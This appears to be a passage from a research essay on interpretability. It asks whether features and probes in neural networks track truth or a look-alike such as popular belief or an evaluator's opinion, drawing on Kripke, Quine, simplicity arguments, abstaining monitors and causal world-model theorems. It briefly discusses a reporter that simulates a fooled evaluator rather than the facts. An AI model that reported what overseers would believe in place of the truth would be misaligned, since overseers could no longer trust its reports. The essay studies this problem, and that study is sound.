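Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a more general doubt about whether past use can fix a rule. In the version that Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, present, somebody has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant "quus":

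x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. Barman and colleagues apply the argument to AI benchmarks, which are also finite. A model's success on a benchmark, even on unusual inputs, is compatible with a rule that gives different results on inputs beyond those tested. In their tests, models that were almost perfect at adding numbers up to the length seen in training failed on longer ones. Many of the six methods they examined for extending that range helped, but none removed the sudden collapse in accuracy.

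The collapse is good evidence that these models hadn't learned to add numbers of any length. But Kripke's argument would apply equally to a model that had never made a mistake.

One reply is based on dispositions, meaning what the person would have answered if asked. Barman and colleagues object that we can then ask how anyone knows the disposition is for plus and not quus. But the reply is stronger for a network than for a person, because we can run the network on 68 + 57 and examine how it gets the answer. If the same components add every column and carry the one, and nothing compares the numbers with 57, the network has no mechanism for quus.

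Every network fails on sums too long for it to process. We can describe it as following the rule for addition and failing at that length, or as following a different rule that matches addition only up to that length. Both descriptions fit the same mechanism. Kripke answers that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which extension is right. But Barman and colleagues point out that a test compares a model only with a fixed record of past judgements.

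One quus-like candidate for what a truth feature refers to is an artificial property that matches truth until 2027 and matches what is widely believed from then on. Tests in 2027 can refute this candidate, but there will always be another that switches later.

### Properties that never come apart

A closed figure made of straight lines has three sides if and only if it has three angles. Suppose a feature in an image classifier is active on triangles. Any input edit that changes the number of sides also changes the number of angles, so the evidence fits both candidates equally well. In Bayes' rule, that makes the fraction below equal to 1:

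odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sides) / P(evidence | angles)

The odds stay where they were, however many environments we test.

Activation edits can still show how the network recognises triangles. If suppressing its corner detectors stops the feature from activating and suppressing its edge detectors doesn't, the network relies on corners. But that doesn't settle whether the feature refers to having three corners or three sides, because counting corners is a good way to find out how many sides a figure has.

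*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares interpreting networks with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". A linguist can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. Demichelis thinks an image classifier has the same problem when it learns "wolf" from photographs that all show wolves in snow, and concludes that we have to settle for partial interpretations.

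The wolf example doesn't justify so much pessimism, because we can use a photograph of a wolf on grass to test whether a feature responds to wolves or to snow. Quine's harder example is a rabbit and its attached parts, which are always in the same place at the same time. In cases like this, the choice of label hardly matters in practice. For example, a monitor for three-sided figures makes exactly the same errors as a monitor for three-angled ones.

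### Can simplicity decide?

A preference for simple properties, like Lewis's preference for natural ones, works well for ruling out quus-like candidates, but it is less reliable for ruling out the possibility that a feature refers to a labeller's opinion.

To measure simplicity, we can count the bits needed to describe a hypothesis and add the bits needed to list the labels it gets wrong. In the 1,000 strawberry scenes, the presence of a strawberry gets 12 labels wrong and the judge's opinion gets 2 wrong. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenes from n, listing the errors takes about

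log₂ C(1000, 12) ≈ 91 bits for the strawberry, and log₂ C(1000, 2) ≈ 19 bits for the opinion

So the judge's opinion wins unless describing it takes at least 72 bits more than describing the strawberry. With 10,000 scenes and the same error rates, it can take about 730 bits more and still win. The strawberry is sure to win only if the labels are correct, because then there are no errors to list and it is the simpler hypothesis.

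A model of human judgement is presumably much more complicated than a model of strawberries. But a system that already models human judgement for other purposes may need only a few extra bits to refer to that model. Arbital suggests limiting how complicated the learned concept can become, but warns that the concept could still include a model of the judge, expressed as very complicated properties of the object.

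Naturalness in Wentworth and Lorell's sense may even favour belief over truth in a model trained on text. Suppose that half of all false rumours catch on, and that a text on the subject affirms a rumour with probability 0.9 if it caught on and 0.1 if it didn't. If we know only that a rumour is false, the probability that two texts both affirm it is

½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

If the texts were independent, the joint probability would be 0.5² = 0.25. Once we know whether the rumour caught on, the texts are independent, and we can infer from a handful of them whether it did. Popularity therefore comes close to meeting both conditions, whereas truth fails the first. Truth would come closer to meeting that condition in data such as measurements, where errors spread less easily between sources.

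The property we want may also be unnatural for the model. *Unsupervised elicitation* methods try to get good answers from a model without any labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to make its own method fail. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better without telling it about that preference. The method did no better than guessing, because the ordinary concept of a good poem doesn't favor mentions of the sun. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that correctness can be similarly hard to elicit when a more salient property, such as political leaning, is present.

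### Can we decline to answer?

A more cautious approach is to keep every candidate that fits the reference set and answer only where they agree. A monitor that kept both truth and wide belief would pass the statement about Tokyo, flag the one about Baghdad, and mark those about Reno and the Great Wall as undecided. This avoids silent failure, at least for the candidates on the list.

The drawback is that the monitor returns no verdict wherever the candidates differ, which is often where its users most need one. We also can't keep every possible candidate, because quus-like ones differ on everything outside the reference set, so the monitor would never return a verdict. We still need some standard, such as simplicity, to decide which candidates to take seriously.

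Arbital suggests that the system could ask people which candidate they meant. It should ask in words, because a judge shown a plastic strawberry would only give it another positive label. People can explain that plastic strawberries don't count even if they couldn't recognise one. But the system then has to interpret the explanation correctly, and the same question of reference arises for its words.

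Tests of abstention have given mixed results. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question whose outputs were unusually far from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector might have reacted partly to the name "Bob", because a version based on ordinary probes still scored 0.78 to 0.85 on three tasks where fine-tuning had hardly changed the models' answers. Those scores were lower than on most of the other tasks, so the errors probably mattered too.

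Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths, with 50% meaning equal confidence about both. Every method without labels for these questions scored below 60%. Combining many probes, which might have revealed disagreement between candidates, made the methods more robust to some look-alikes but didn't solve the problem.

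### Can our purpose decide?

We could also let the referent depend on what we want the label for. A diamond made of carbon-14 may work as well as any other in a drill bit, because the bonds are the same, but its radioactivity would be a serious drawback in a wedding ring. Including or excluding carbon-14 would both be consistent with how people used "carbon" before they knew about neutrons, so we can choose whichever suits our purpose. We can also choose whether a label refers to having three sides or having three angles, and neither choice can lead to an error.

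Knowing our purpose doesn't settle whether a feature follows the truth or what a labeller would say. We want to know whether the diamond is in the vault, so we count a reporter fooled by the camera as mistaken. But wanting a feature that follows the truth doesn't make a particular feature do so.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Behaviour can sometimes show that a model has separated two properties, even if nobody has found the separation inside it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision to maximise its average payoff. It assumes that the agent has information about which change has occurred in its environment, and makes the best choice after every change in a large set. The set includes changes to each variable and changes that happen only with a certain probability. The paper proves that, in almost all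 environments of this kind, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its payoff.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent can repeat a rumour or stay silent. Repeating a true rumour earns 1, repeating a false one costs 2, and silence earns nothing. Rumours are true with an unknown probability p. With probability q, we intervene to make the rumour true, and otherwise we leave it alone. Repeating it then earns, on average,

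q + (1 − q)(p − 2(1 − p)) = q + (1 − q)(3p − 2)

If p is 0.5, this rises above zero at q = 1/3. So if we see the agent switch from staying silent to repeating at q = 1/3, we can infer that p = 0.5. We can use more complex mixtures of changes to infer how the variables depend on one another. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best available, the reconstructed model is only approximately right. When the shortfall in payoff is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

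Suppose an agent's payoff depends on whether a statement is true and also on whether its audience already believes it. If the agent still chooses well when we change the truth and the audience's belief separately, its choices must reflect a model that separates the two. The theorem applies to a human simulator too. The diamond affects the camera image, which affects the evaluator's opinion and so the agent's reward. An agent that simulates the evaluator well under every such change must have modelled the diamond too. Its answers wouldn't reveal whether the diamond was there, but a better reporter would have the information needed to work it out.

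The conditions are hard to meet. No practical test covers every change to every variable, and the theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of its environment, which is doubtful for a model that talks to people. It also assumes that we know the payoff, but an agent may have learned a different goal, as Friedl and colleagues point out. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases in which changing a variable never changes the average payoff. For example, if a variable affects only how widely the payoff varies, we can learn nothing about it from the agent's choices.

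We learn much less from success in a single environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects perfectly. They ask which it would choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models fit everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. We can't tell from the AI's past choices which model it uses, so we can't predict which treatment it would prefer.

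Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't show where the network separates truth from popularity. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone could reconstruct the model from the policy. A huge table listing the best choice after every change would satisfy this condition without any internal state for truth. A real network could have separate directions for truth and popularity in one layer, or it could separate them only in later layers or when a prompt requires it. A probe could therefore find a mixture of the two in an agent that separates them in other layers or on other prompts. If the agent's behaviour shows that it can separate them, researchers should search other layers and try other prompts before concluding that the agent confuses truth with popularity.
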